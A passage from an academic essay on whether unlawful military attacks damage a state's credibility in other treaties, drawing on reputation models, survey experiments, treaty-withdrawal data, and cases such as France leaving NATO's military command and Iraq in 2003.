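Circumstances matter just as much, because they change how likely a reliable state was to attack. The table keeps the original beliefs and varies only this likelihood.

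| Chance that a reliable state would attack in this situation | Chance that an opportunist would | Belief that the attacker is reliable | Expected compliance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 23% | 68% |
| 20% | 40% | 54% | 79% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% | 84.5% |

In the last row, both types were equally likely to attack, so observers have no reason to change their beliefs about the state's type, even if the attack was illegal.

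Guzman's theory helps interpret this result. Other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply until the sacrifice exceeds some high level, X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, Y. A breach hurts a good reputation when the sacrifice lay between Y and X, because a reliable state would have complied. Above X, every state breaches. An attacker that calls its strike a last chance to prevent destruction is in effect claiming that the sacrifice was above X. Critics who answer that the threat was years away, or that talks were making progress, are placing it below X. The legal argument about imminence is therefore also an argument about how much the attack should alarm other states, although lawyers and trade ministries may reach different conclusions.

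By the same calculation, each obligation the state keeps raises the odds that it is reliable by a factor of 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Five kept promises more than offset one violation, as long as an opportunist might have broken them. Guzman notes that Iceland would gain no credit by signing a treaty with Lesotho in which each promised not to invade the other, since neither was going to anyway. To repair its reputation, a state that has just used force unlawfully would have to comply when complying was to its disadvantage, and in arms control such occasions may be years apart.

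### How governments contest the charge

Governments know that much depends on how others explain a violation, so they try to supply the explanation themselves. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, sort governments' responses into three groups. A government can atone by accepting the rule and apologizing or promising to do better. It can disassociate itself by blaming somebody else, as the Bush administration did when it attributed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib to a few soldiers. Or it can attack the rule or the body that enforces it, for instance by saying that the national interest comes first.

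In May 2020 Morse and Pratt tested these responses on 2,529 Americans. Respondents read that a future American government had violated a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. Some then read one of the defences, while a control group read that an expert body had found a violation but saw no government reply. More than 60 per cent of the control group thought further violations likely. Atonement lowered this to 45 per cent. Blaming a low-level bureaucrat helped less. Attacking the rule made respondents expect more violations, but it raised their belief that the government looked after its own citizens by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. These effects were similar across all three issue areas. A later finding by the experts that the government had complied after all helped more than any defence.

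The respondents were judging their own government, and none of the violations involved an attack on another country, so the figures can't be applied to foreign ministries. The conflict between audiences probably still applies, though. Hawkish respondents gave a government less credit for lawfulness than dovish ones did, and a leader who has just ordered an air strike is likely to depend on hawkish supporters. A speech that puts national interest above international law pleases those supporters, but foreign governments hear it too. If a government says it will break any rule for a sufficient national interest, they have reason to think that includes its other treaties.

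An attack should do less damage to a state's credibility in other agreements if the government claims self-defence. The government then accepts the rule and disputes only whether it broke it, which suggests that it will go on treating rules as binding. But the claim has to be believable. A government that stretches the words "armed attack" to cover a distant danger gives its partners reason to wonder how it will read the exceptions in their own agreements. Zimmermann (2025), in *Self-Presentation in International Law*, observes that scholars have studied reputation and legal interpretation separately. In the case of attacks, the two should be studied together.

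### Force as a sign of danger

The arguments so far apply to violations of any treaty, but force also frightens people. Andrew Blandford argues in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* that scholars have underestimated how much an unlawful attack harms the attacker because they count only the treaties it fails to get. Other states may also form alliances against the attacker, arm themselves, and refuse it informal help such as air bases, overflight rights, troops or votes at the UN.

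Blandford combines two ideas. Stephen Walt, a scholar of alliances, holds that states band together against whichever state seems most threatening, judging by its power, closeness, offensive weapons and intentions. Intentions are the hardest of these to observe. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people who want to coordinate but can't easily agree how will often settle on whatever stands out, as drivers at a jammed junction will obey a bystander who starts directing traffic. A breach of the rule against force stands out, so it gives frightened governments a common moment to respond. It also draws attention to the attack and suggests that the attacker no longer accepts a limit it once accepted. Blandford accepts that a lawful attack would also alarm people, but thinks an unlawful one will usually alarm them more.

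His best case is from 1946, when President Truman's special counsel, Clark Clifford, and Clifford's assistant George Elsey wrote a long memorandum on relations with the Soviet Union. They listed Soviet failures to comply with fifteen agreements made between 1942 and 1945, and said that one could forecast Soviet policy from "the manner in which the U.S.S.R. has maintained her agreements". They recommended that the United States be militarily strong, help threatened democracies, and refuse to consider any disarmament proposal while Soviet aggression remained possible. Six months later, Truman announced the first policy that grew out of this advice.

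The memorandum shows officials reasoning from broken promises about elections and occupied territory to a refusal to negotiate on arms, as we would expect if damage spreads between agreements. It is weaker evidence that the breaches caused the refusal. Clifford wrote it like a lawyer's brief, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe regardless of what Stalin had signed. The historian Melvyn Leffler, whom Blandford cites, argues that the United States had also kept some wartime agreements and disregarded others. Elsey later thought that Truman had made too much of the "rather narrow point" of whether the Russians kept agreements. The case also falls within security policy, where Downs and Jones would also expect the damage to spread.

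Latin America is harder for Blandford to explain. The United States backed a coup in Guatemala in 1954 and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, sent troops into several countries, and in 1986 lost a case at the International Court of Justice over its support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Most governments in the region still sided with Washington. Blandford argues that they were too weak and too far from other protectors to resist. This is reasonable, but it means that an unlawful attack produces hostile alliances only where the frightened states can find another protector.

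Fear can also prevent an agreement without any change in the attacker's reputation for compliance. In the same arms limit example, suppose an attack leaves a neighbour's estimate of the attacker's compliance at 84.5 per cent but convinces the neighbour that the attacker would exploit any advantage by striking. If the loss from being cheated is now nine times the gain from compliance, instead of four, the neighbour needs 90 per cent confidence and will refuse to sign. The same might happen with a gas pipeline or a contract for military electronics, but is unlikely with a treaty on tuna. A researcher who saw only the refusals could easily mistake them for evidence that the neighbour had less trust in the attacker's compliance.

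### Whether concessions buy safety

The steps a coercer takes to make its threats believable can make its assurances less believable. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this the assurance dilemma and argues that it explains why severe and believable threats often fail. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his later book on coercion, reports that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on who did the count.

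An attack can make a state's threats more believable and still weaken its bargaining position. Suppose a target would lose c by conceding and D if attacked, and it puts the chance of attack at t if it defies the threat and at a if it complies. Its expected loss is tD if it defies and c + aD if it concedes, so it should concede only if (t − a)D is greater than c. Let D be 100 and c be 25. If t is 0.4 and a is 0.1, the target expects to lose 40 by defying and 35 by conceding, so it concedes. The coercer then bombs a third country that had been negotiating with it. The target now believes the threat more and raises t to 0.7, but it also raises a to 0.5. It expects to lose 70 by defying and 75 by conceding, so it defies.

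The same strike can therefore raise a state's reputation for resolve and still reduce its influence. If a had risen only to 0.2, the strike would have made concession more attractive, as its planners presumably hoped. The effect depends on whether the target thinks the victim could have avoided the attack by complying.

Pauly gives three reasons targets fear punishment even after they comply. The coercer may have other demands tied to the same punishment. Another state with its own grievance may attack regardless of the deal. The concession may also reveal something, such as a hidden laboratory, that leads the coercer to demand more. An unlawful strike increases the first fear if it suggests that the attacker wanted to remove the government all along. It increases the second if an ally carried out the strike and the coercer could not or did not prevent it.

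Other governments cite the case of Libya. In 2003 American and British officials spent months persuading Muammar Qaddafi that they would not attack him once he disarmed, and he gave up his weapons programmes. In 2011 their aircraft helped to topple him. North Korean state media later said that the United States had "coaxed" Libya into disarming and then swallowed it up. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to Pauly's book, also quotes a 2018 editorial for North Korean readers that called compromise with imperialists "essentially a death sentence", which is some evidence that the earlier statement was more than propaganda. The Security Council had authorized force in 2011 to protect Libyan civilians, although critics said the campaign went well beyond that. A broken assurance can therefore make other governments afraid to disarm whether or not the attack was legal.

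Such a record does not make agreement impossible. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's death. Pauly credits American efforts to separate the nuclear sanctions from disputes over missiles and foreign policy. But Iran had not yet been bombed during its own negotiations, which would have made agreement harder.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is perhaps a more surprising case. The United States had sponsored the Bay of Pigs landing only eighteen months earlier, yet an American pledge not to invade Cuba helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to remove Soviet missiles from the island. Russian archives suggest that he was ready to accept the pledge even before President Kennedy secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Pauly presents this as a minority view. The pledge also protected another country rather than Khrushchev's own, and he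 had a nuclear arsenal in case the Americans broke it, while a state without one has to rely much more on the attacker's word.

### Do governments learn from the past at all?

All these mechanisms assume that governments use past conduct to predict future conduct. The strongest doubts about that assumption come from research on resolve. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether that side backed down last time. If leaders judged treaty promises the same way, a bombing would affect the attacker's credibility with a trading partner only if it changed what the attacker stood to gain from trade.

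Press studied military crises, where the stakes are enormous and leaders have good reason to assess the balance of forces closely. Treaty partners usually have more time and longer records to consult. Interests and past conduct are also not fully separate, because one way to find out what a government wants is to look at what it has done. A state that bombs a reactor has given evidence of how much it fears a hostile state getting nuclear weapons. Someone following Press's method would use that evidence to estimate the state's interests, even though it comes from past conduct.

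In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which Blandford summarizes, Jonathan Mercer objects that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. Only a judgment about character can become a reputation. Mercer concluded that a government can't count on getting the reputation for resolve it wants, because friends and enemies will explain the same act differently.

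Applied to an unlawful attack, Mercer's theory predicts that the victim and its friends will decide that the attacker is lawless, while governments that were glad to see the target destroyed will say that the attacker had no choice. Most of the distrust then comes from states that already had little trust in the attacker. The theory also implies that trust is harder to repair than Bayes' rule suggests. If the attacker keeps its next five agreements, a hostile government will attribute this to pressure or convenience rather than trustworthiness. The theory cannot easily predict how countries that neither liked nor disliked the attack will react, and such countries hold most of the seats in any large negotiation.

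Blandford draws a different lesson from Mercer, which is that a sensible government should expect an attack to harm its reputation, since rivals will read it as a sign of character. He contrasts these rivals with lenders, who Michael Tomz found, in a study of three centuries of sovereign debt, interpret a record of repayment fairly carefully and allow for the borrower's situation. Lenders have financial data and can spread their money among many borrowers, whereas a defence ministry has poor information about its rivals and may not survive a mistake. If that is right, the segmented reputations described in the previous section should be most common in finance and trade, and a crude general distrust most common in security.

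Jervis and colleagues find that scholars increasingly agree that reputation matters in world politics, though they are still working out under what conditions. They also complain that scholars pay too little attention to the psychology of the people doing the judging. The sceptics are probably wrong that past conduct never counts, but nearly all the evidence against them is about resolve.

### Governments that leave office

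Brewster doubts that a government will protect its state's reputation, because a broken promise harms the state for decades while the government that breaks it may have only two years left. That government has little reason to care about negotiations that its successors will lose. Its concern for the near future also varies. An American president may value the country's reputation more in the first year of a term than in a re-election year, and a dictator may look far ahead when secure but no further than the month during an uprising. Parties last longer than leaders, but they still have to win the next election.

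This is mainly an objection to the idea that reputation prevents violations. Other governments may severely distrust an attacker even if its leaders never considered their state's reputation. Brewster also infers from the Guantanamo example that when observers blame the state itself, no single government can do much about the damage, so none has much reason to try.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, an election follows the attack that cut expected compliance from 84.5 to 68 per cent, and observers see an even chance that the new government is a fresh start. They should then expect about 76 per cent compliance, so half the loss is recovered before the new government has done anything. Blandford doubts that observers would put the chance that high. In many of the states that others fear most, the same people stay in power for a long time, and foreigners find domestic politics hard to read.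 A change of leader will therefore seldom persuade them without new evidence of compliance.

Elections can also bring in a government that is less willing than its predecessor to keep promises, a problem that Brewster's account leaves out. Pauly suggests that large swings between parties make it harder for democracies to give assurances. In 2018, for example, the Trump administration reimposed the sanctions that the Obama administration had waived under the nuclear deal with Iran. A state that disarms in return for a promise of safety usually cannot rearm quickly, so it has to consider every government that might take office in the other country while it is still weak.

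## What experiments and treaty records show

A few researchers have tested how much a broken promise damages a state's other agreements. Some asked people how much they would trust a state that had violated an agreement, and others counted the agreements that governments later joined.

### An ally breaks a treaty

In an experiment published in 2019, Matthew Kim tested whether breaking an agreement on one subject lowers trust in a state's promises on another. In October 2016, 1,098 Americans read that South Korea, their ally, had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that independent monitors had found South Korea violating the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces, while others read that it had kept the treaty. Both groups learned that the United States was considering a new agreement to stop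 South Korea from destroying historical artefacts in wartime, and said how likely South Korea was to keep it.

Americans who had read about the violation put the likelihood 23.3 percentage points lower than those who had read about compliance. Kim converted these figures from a seven-point scale, so the difference is a drop of about one and a half steps on that scale, not a measured change in probability. The drop is still large, even though the two promises concerned different subjects. Downs and Jones could attribute some of it to shared incentives, since the same war would tempt a government to break both promises.

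The 23.3 points probably overstate the damage, because the comparison group had just read good news about South Korea, and Kim had no group that read nothing about the country's record. In the earlier example of reliable and opportunist states, observers start with an estimate of 84.5 per cent for a state's compliance elsewhere. They raise it to about 87.5 per cent if they see the state keep a promise and lower it to 68 per cent if they see a violation. The gap between the two groups is almost 20 points, but the violation accounts for fewer than 17 of them.

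Kim then kept the violation fixed and changed the subject of the new treaty. Americans had the least confidence in a new treaty on prisoners. Their confidence was 4.7 points higher for the treaty on artefacts, and a further 10.0 points higher for an agreement limiting South Korean tariffs on American goods. Confidence in the artefacts treaty fell sharply even though it covered a different subject from the broken treaty. Kim is therefore wrong to write at one point as if a breach in one area had left Americans' beliefs about other areas untouched.

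It is harder to say whether confidence in the tariff agreement fell too, because everyone who answered the question about tariffs had read about the violation. There is no record of what Americans would have expected if South Korea had complied. Kim acknowledges this problem. Americans may think South Korea is more likely to honour a trade deal than a rule about monuments, however it treats prisoners. The table shows how much the result depends on what Americans would have expected without the violation.

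| Americans' confidence in South Korea on tariffs before the violation, compared with artefacts | Implied loss of confidence on tariffs |
|---|---|
| 13.3 points lower | none |
| the same | 13.3 points |
| 10 points higher | 23.3 points |

If Americans began equally confident about all three subjects, the violation lowered their confidence in South Korea by 28 points on prisoners, 23.3 on artefacts and 13.3 on tariffs. The damage would then shrink as subjects became less related to the violation, like Guzman's ripples, but the loss on tariffs would still be more than half the loss on artefacts. The violation would have done no harm on tariffs only if Americans had begun much less trusting of South Korea on tariffs than on monuments. It would have done equal harm on artefacts and tariffs if they had begun 10 points more trusting on tariffs than on artefacts, which is plausible.

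Kim tried to settle the matter by asking respondents to explain their answers. Americans who expected compliance on a new subject tended to say that the earlier violation had little to do with that subject, and seldom said that the new treaty was easier to keep. People's explanations of their own answers are weak evidence, but these give more support to the idea that the damage fades on less related subjects than to the idea that expectations of compliance differed from the start.

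### What offenders expect others to think

In November 2016 a polling firm gave 1,000 South Koreans a matching questionnaire, which asked how likely Americans would be to believe that South Korea would keep the new treaty. The American survey measured what Kim calls first-order beliefs, or beliefs about how a state will behave, while the South Korean survey measured second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what other people believe.

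South Koreans also expected the violation to damage trust, by 12.6 points for the artefacts treaty. Kim warns against comparing this with the American figure, because translation and other national differences affect both. The South Koreans expected Americans to be 5.9 points more trusting about artefacts than about prisoners. They expected almost no further difference between artefacts and tariffs (1.7 points, which could easily be chance), and one of them wrote, "We already lost their trust."

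The citizens of the offending state therefore expected a broader loss of trust than the foreigners reported. Kim connects this with what the political scientist Shiping Tang calls the "cult of reputation", in which leaders worry constantly about their own state's reputation but take little notice of how other states have behaved. If governments think like Kim's South Koreans, fear of spillover may restrain them even where the spillover is modest. Officials' laments about their own country's credibility, like the one after the failed landing at Port-au-Prince, would also be poor evidence of what foreigners think.

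The comparison is flawed because nationality and type of belief changed together. South Koreans depend on the American alliance for their defence and may fear losing American trust on any subject. Americans asked about a violation by their own government might worry much less. This matters because several of the states most likely to carry out a contested use of force are great powers, like the United States.

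### Broken promises by rivals

Americans had reasons to judge South Korea leniently. If Mercer is right that a state's friends and enemies explain the same act differently, a rival's violation should damage its credibility more than an ally's would. An experiment in May 2024 tested this on 1,515 Americans, who read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then said how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments.

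All respondents read about the same build-up but only half learned of the broken promise, so any difference between the two groups came from the broken promise rather than the added danger. An unlawful attack usually involves both, and few studies separate them. Learning of the broken promise lowered belief in China's commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. For Japan, the fall was 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share of respondents who believed China's commitments fell by 18 percentage points, while the 5-point fall for Japan was not statistically significant.

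The question about future commitments did not specify a subject, but respondents had just read about islands and weapons and may have been thinking of military promises. Their willingness to work with either government did not fall significantly. Evidently people can doubt a state's word and still want to deal with it, as the threshold for signing an agreement would lead us to expect when there is much to gain.

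Lost trust can matter more when a state is deciding whether to give in to a threat. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and promised peaceful relations in return. Respondents also read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands. Some were told that China had kept the agreement, and the rest that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

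Americans believed more strongly that China would leave their forces alone after a concession if China had kept its bargain with Vietnam. Their average rating rose from about 1.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, and they became about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. China's treatment of Vietnam did not affect whether they believed its threat. These results support Pauly's claim that threats and assurances depend on different things, and they show that people judge an assurance by how the coercer has treated others.

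Cebul and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about the effect of broken promises alone. When China presses Vietnam for more territory, it goes back on a deal but also shows that it wants more territory, so respondents could be reacting to either. Both disputes also concerned islands, so Downs and Jones would have expected respondents to carry their conclusions from one to the other. Cebul and colleagues did not ask whether respondents would trust China to keep a trade agreement.

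### When the accusation is aggression

Participants in these experiments were never told that a state had launched an unlawful attack. Morse and Pratt (2025) studied a closer case in *Smoke and Mirrors*, using survey experiments to test how people respond when a foreign government is accused of military aggression or human rights abuses, and whether the government's replies reduce demand for punishment.

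Among Americans, support for punishment fell when a government denied the facts or claimed that special circumstances made the law inapplicable. Attacking the law itself had no significant effect. Contradiction by an international organization cancelled the effect of a denial, but only part of the effect of claiming special circumstances.

A claim of self-defence, like Israel's in June 2025, is usually an argument about circumstances. The results suggest that such an argument will persuade some people even after an international body has rejected it. A government may therefore face only minor consequences for an attack that most lawyers think illegal. The mild reactions of many states to the 2026 attack on Iran also suggest this.

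But Morse and Pratt measured support for punishment, which may lead to a linkage penalty without any loss of trust.

Onlookers also have to believe the accusation, which depends heavily on who makes it. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries not firmly aligned with either the West or its adversaries. Some read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, and some read that the International Criminal Court had. The American accusation made people less likely to think Russia guilty, less willing to support sanctions, and less inclined to trust the United States as a source of information. The court's accusation had mostly small positive effects, many of them too small to distinguish from chance.

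Chaudoin and Lim found that these onlookers' views of Russia's guilt depended partly on their existing opinions of Russia and its accuser. War crimes concern how a state fights, not whether it was entitled to fight, but existing opinions probably affect how people judge accusations of aggression too. If the main accuser is the attacker's rival, many people may never accept that the attacker broke a promise, so they will have no reason to doubt its other promises.

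No published experiment appears to have tested this question directly. To do so, researchers would describe a lawful attack to one group and an unlawful attack of equal size to another, then ask both groups whether the attacker would keep agreements on arms, trade and fishing. They would also vary whether the attacker was a friend or an enemy.

### From voters to governments

Officials who negotiate treaties may reason differently from the ordinary citizens surveyed. Cebul and colleagues cite research that found experienced policymakers more patient than the public and better at anticipating an opponent's choices. They argue that officials would still draw the same kinds of inference as their respondents, though perhaps stronger or weaker ones. Their results held among the respondents who most resembled policymakers.

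Morse and Pratt recruited foreign policy professionals from around the world through LinkedIn and found that they responded much as the American public did. Diplomats from richer and poorer countries appeared to react differently to an accused government's arguments. The sample had about 300 people, according to Chaudoin and Lim, so comparisons between subgroups are uncertain.

This is fairly good evidence that officials, like voters, make allowances for excuses. It is less helpful for deciding whether reputations are general or segmented, because that dispute is about fine distinctions. Members of the public who know nothing of South Korea's trade record have little to go on except the story about prisoners, which trade officials need less because they know the record. Kim's experiment may therefore exaggerate the spillover in a trade ministry. But it could also understate it, because respondents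 lose nothing by trusting South Korea too much, while officials may be held responsible for doing so.

### What governments do after a treaty exit

Treaty records avoid this problem because they show what governments did. Schmidt's study, the largest, covers 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010, from which states withdrew 1,430 times. Many withdrawals were cooperative, as when members ended an obsolete agreement together. In 572 cases, one state left while others remained bound. Schmidt focused on the 222 of these that were the first from their treaty, because one exit tends to encourage more.

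He then compared the remaining members with states that had never joined the treaty, measuring how often each group ratified other treaties to which the leaver already belonged. Because ratifications might have been falling everywhere, he used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change among members after the exit and subtracts the change among non-members over the same period.

Schmidt illustrates the method with a small imaginary network of states, one of which leaves a treaty. Two other members of that treaty joined an average of 1.5 treaties with that state before it left and 0.5 afterwards. For four non-members, the average fell from 1 to 0.5. The drop was 0.5 larger for members, so the estimated effect of the exit is a loss of 0.5 treaties per member. For the real data, he matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar power, political systems, and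 histories of cooperation and trade with the state that left.

After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer other treaties with it over the next seven years than they would have if they had followed the trend among non-members. The shortfall was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four. Schmidt calculates that in a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, they would have joined the departing state in other treaties 368 times over the seven years but did so 339 times, or about one fewer treaty per member. No general decline before the exits could explain the shortfall, and excluding any single state from the analysis made little difference.

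The effect is small, but the measure can miss distrust. A government that distrusts a state that has left a treaty still has little reason to stay out of a convention with eighty other parties. Distrust should be easier to see in agreements between two states, but Schmidt excluded these because the records often do not show which side ended them. The measure also misses changes in a treaty's terms, such as a demand for stricter inspections.

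Because non-members were indifferent to a state's exit, Schmidt concludes that reputation does not explain the pattern. News of an exit is public, so if it revealed that a state was unreliable, non-members should have reacted too. He proposes that direct experience matters more than information. The members have lost something and quarrelled publicly with the departing state, and their relations with it suffer.

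Leaving a treaty is normally lawful, which complicates this conclusion. The departing state failed to give the notice the treaty required in only two of the 222 cases. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China gave none when it left the International Rice Commission. States that simply stop complying rarely appear in the records. Schmidt himself suggests that leaving openly instead of cheating may show respect for the rules. Outsiders who saw a state follow the exit procedure may have had nothing to hold against it, so their indifference is weak evidence of how they would react to an illegal act.

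Great powers may be the exception. Members reacted more strongly when a major power left, which counts against Downs and Jones's view that strong states suffer less reputational harm. In those cases, non-members also seem to have joined slightly fewer treaties with the departing power, although Schmidt offers this only as a description of the trend.

Recent experiments on withdrawal also found little reaction abroad. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026) describes surveys about the Paris Agreement on climate change. After the United States announced its exit in January 2025, Republican support for the agreement fell by 9.3 points. Argentines who read about the exit did not meaningfully change their views of the agreement or of international law. But the surveys did not measure whether they trusted the United States less, which could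 happen even if they still supported the agreement.

The same surveys also found that Argentines who read that their own country might leave an agreement became less supportive of international law and of other agreements, mainly those on human rights and security. If a government's withdrawal lowers its own voters' support for other treaties, foreigners have good reason to expect the country to comply less with them, even if they learn nothing new about the government's character. An attack that leaders defend by belittling the UN Charter might have a similar effect on their supporters, though these experiments did not test this.

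### Did the damage cross issue areas?

Schmidt also tested whether leaving one type of treaty reduced cooperation in another. He grouped economic and security treaties together because an exit from them imposes direct losses on the other members. He put human rights and environmental treaties in a second group because the losses are smaller or more widely shared. After a state left a treaty in either group, the remaining members joined fewer treaties of that group with it. Exits from economic and security treaties also clearly reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation, and some of that decline seemed to begin before the state left.

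The study's design cannot show that breaking a security commitment damages trade. Security and trade are in the same group, so a state that left a defence treaty and then found fewer partners for trade treaties would count as an example of damage within a group. Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones, so the result for the combined group mostly reflects exits from economic treaties.

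Many treaties, such as environmental treaties that regulate trade, also belong to both groups. When Schmidt removed them, the spillover between groups weakened. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties then also appeared to have some effect on economic and security cooperation, though part of the change may again have preceded the exit. There is reasonable evidence that damage can cross issue areas, but much weaker support for the claim that only economic and security exits have this effect.

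### France and NATO in 1966

Because there were so few exits from security treaties to count, Schmidt examined one in detail. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was leaving NATO's military arrangements and that allied forces had to leave France. Schmidt classifies this as an exit from the alliance's treaty on the status of forces, which governs members' troops stationed in one another's countries. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that moving out would cost between $175 million and $275 million.

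De Gaulle's order for American troops to leave France should have surprised nobody, since he had been loosening the country's ties to NATO for years and the allies had begun preparing in 1965. Washington told its diplomats to avoid reprisals "no matter what the temptation", but American officials were angry. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked de Gaulle whether the order included the dead Americans in France's military cemeteries. From 1966, NATO members joined fewer multilateral treaties with France, relative to other countries, and the gap did not close until 1972.

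Some of what followed was meant to punish France. American officials decided to press West Germany to offer terms for keeping French troops on its soil that they expected France to find unacceptable. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard welcomed the idea and compared de Gaulle's breach of "solemn agreements" to Hitler's conduct in 1938. Britain used France's isolation to revive its bid to join the European Economic Community, and the United States used it to push through a round of trade talks. These governments could punish France or exploit the quarrel without thinking that France would break its next promise.

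Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, also seems to have revised his beliefs about France's sincerity. He had urged politeness before the announcement, but afterwards he decided that France's proposals for reforming NATO, which went back to 1958, had been a ruse. His doubt about whether French negotiators meant what they said could have applied to talks on any subject. The episode thus involved both reputational damage and linkage penalties, and a count of ratifications cannot separate them.

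Countries outside the alliance reacted differently. The Soviet ambassador said his government would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Schmidt takes this as a sign that Moscow did not doubt French reliability, but the Soviet Union had an obvious interest in splitting its enemies and might have made the offer even if it distrusted France. Schmidt also searched two months of *The Japan Times* and found no comment on the crisis by a Japanese official, though such silence is compatible with almost any opinion of France.

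The recovery came soon after de Gaulle resigned in 1969 and died the following year. Many allies had seen the policy as his own and expected France to return eventually. Brewster would expect a reputation to recover this way when observers blame a leader rather than the state. But in the wider data, Schmidt found that a change of leader made no substantive difference to the loss of cooperation, though few leaders are as closely identified with a policy as de Gaulle was with this one.

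### Broken alliances and a treaty with no outsiders

Studies of alliances come closer to the subject of unlawful force because they include promises that states broke. Research by Douglas Gibler and by Mark Crescenzi and colleagues indicates that states with a record of abandoning allies find it harder to form new alliances. According to Schmidt, Crescenzi and colleagues argue that a government judges a possible ally by how that ally treated states that resemble the government's own and have similar foreign policies. If they are right, an unlawful attack should make other governments warier of the attacker, especially those most like the victim.

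Crescenzi has also argued that states find it harder to compromise with an opponent known for violence, because they trust it less to keep a settlement. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new ones, but that finding concerns a reputation for resolve, not for keeping agreements. All of these studies compare one kind of security behaviour with another, so they cannot show whether a broken alliance or a violent record makes a state less credible on trade.

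Schmidt's results are also hard to apply to an attack because almost every state is a party to the UN Charter. He found that exits from large treaties did more damage than exits from small ones, and that exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members had no significant effect. An attacker should lose some cooperation with nearly every state if governments react to any breach of a treaty they share. If they react only when the breach harms them, the damage should be confined largely to the victim and its friends.

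Schmidt's theory includes both shared membership and direct loss, but his method cannot separate their effects here because it requires a comparison group of non-members, and almost every state is a party to the Charter. Researchers can still compare countries that were close to the victim with countries that were not, but those countries usually differed in their opinion of the attacker before the attack. Researchers therefore need to examine what particular governments agreed to and refused before and after particular wars.

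## Trade and security cooperation after Iraq in 2003 and Crimea in 2014

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 without a new Security Council resolution, arguing that earlier resolutions on Iraq's weapons already authorized force. Most international lawyers disagreed. In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, saying it was protecting Russian speakers and respecting a local vote to join Russia. The UN General Assembly declared the vote invalid. Both states had pending negotiations with governments that condemned them, so both cases provide evidence of what those governments were still willing to sign.

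### European trade talks during the Iraq war

Brooks and Wohlforth looked for signs that other states had cooperated less with the United States on unrelated subjects after 2003, and found none. Their evidence on trade comes from the political scientist John Odell, who interviewed European diplomats in Geneva that year, during the Doha Round of WTO trade negotiations. None claimed that the quarrel over Iraq had affected the talks. They also said that European firms would have objected to any attempt to link the two.

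This is useful but fairly weak evidence. Brooks and Wohlforth relied on Odell's recollection of the interviews, which he sent them in November 2005, and they do not say how many diplomats were interviewed. Their own argument about specialized ministries also implies that trade specialists are the officials who would react least to a war.

Public statements from the time provide a partial check. Shortly before the invasion, a BusinessWeek reporter asked Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, whether the tension was spilling over into trade. "Maybe not at this stage, but we'd better be careful," he replied, in an interview reprinted as Magnusson's *Keeping trade and war separate* (2007). On 19 March he and the agriculture commissioner told colleagues there were still good reasons for optimism, according to Agence Europe's *Lamy and Fischler say Doha Round is not jeopardised by Iraq crisis*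 (2003). Two weeks later he said he and "a few others" were trying to keep the tensions out of trade and investment, according to AFP's *EU trade commissioner joins chorus of concern over war's economic fallout* (2003). Lamy evidently thought spillover was possible, and his efforts may be one reason the diplomats saw so little of it.

These officials feared spillover from anger and distraction rather than from a loss of trust. Lamy spoke of anger. The head of the WTO, Supachai Panitchpakdi, warned that the war would divert minds from trade, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Hugo Paemen, a former EU ambassador to Washington, also thought it would be hard to concentrate on trade, but he said in Reuters' *IRAQ TENSIONS POS THREATS TO WTO TALKS* (2003) that the round was in trouble anyway. When Lamy did complain about American compliance with trade rules, he urged Washington to rewrite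 a tax law that the WTO had ruled against, as Lever reported in *Trade chiefs still at odds* (2003). A theory of separate reputations would predict that his complaint about compliance would concern trade.

The Europeans might have kept trade separate from Iraq for two other reasons. The European Commission negotiates trade agreements for all EU members, and Lamy told Magnusson that the Commission had no position on Iraq. The members were also divided, with Britain and Spain supporting the invasion. France and Germany could not have imposed a trade penalty on their own.

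Germany may also have objected more to the war itself than to the breach of the Charter. Brooks and Wohlforth point out in *International Relations Theory and the Case Against Unilateralism* (2005) that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder promised to oppose an invasion even if the Security Council approved it. His opposition is therefore poor evidence that he thought the United States had broken a promise by invading. If he did not think so, the invasion would have given his government no reason to expect the United States to break other promises.

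### New security agreements after the invasion

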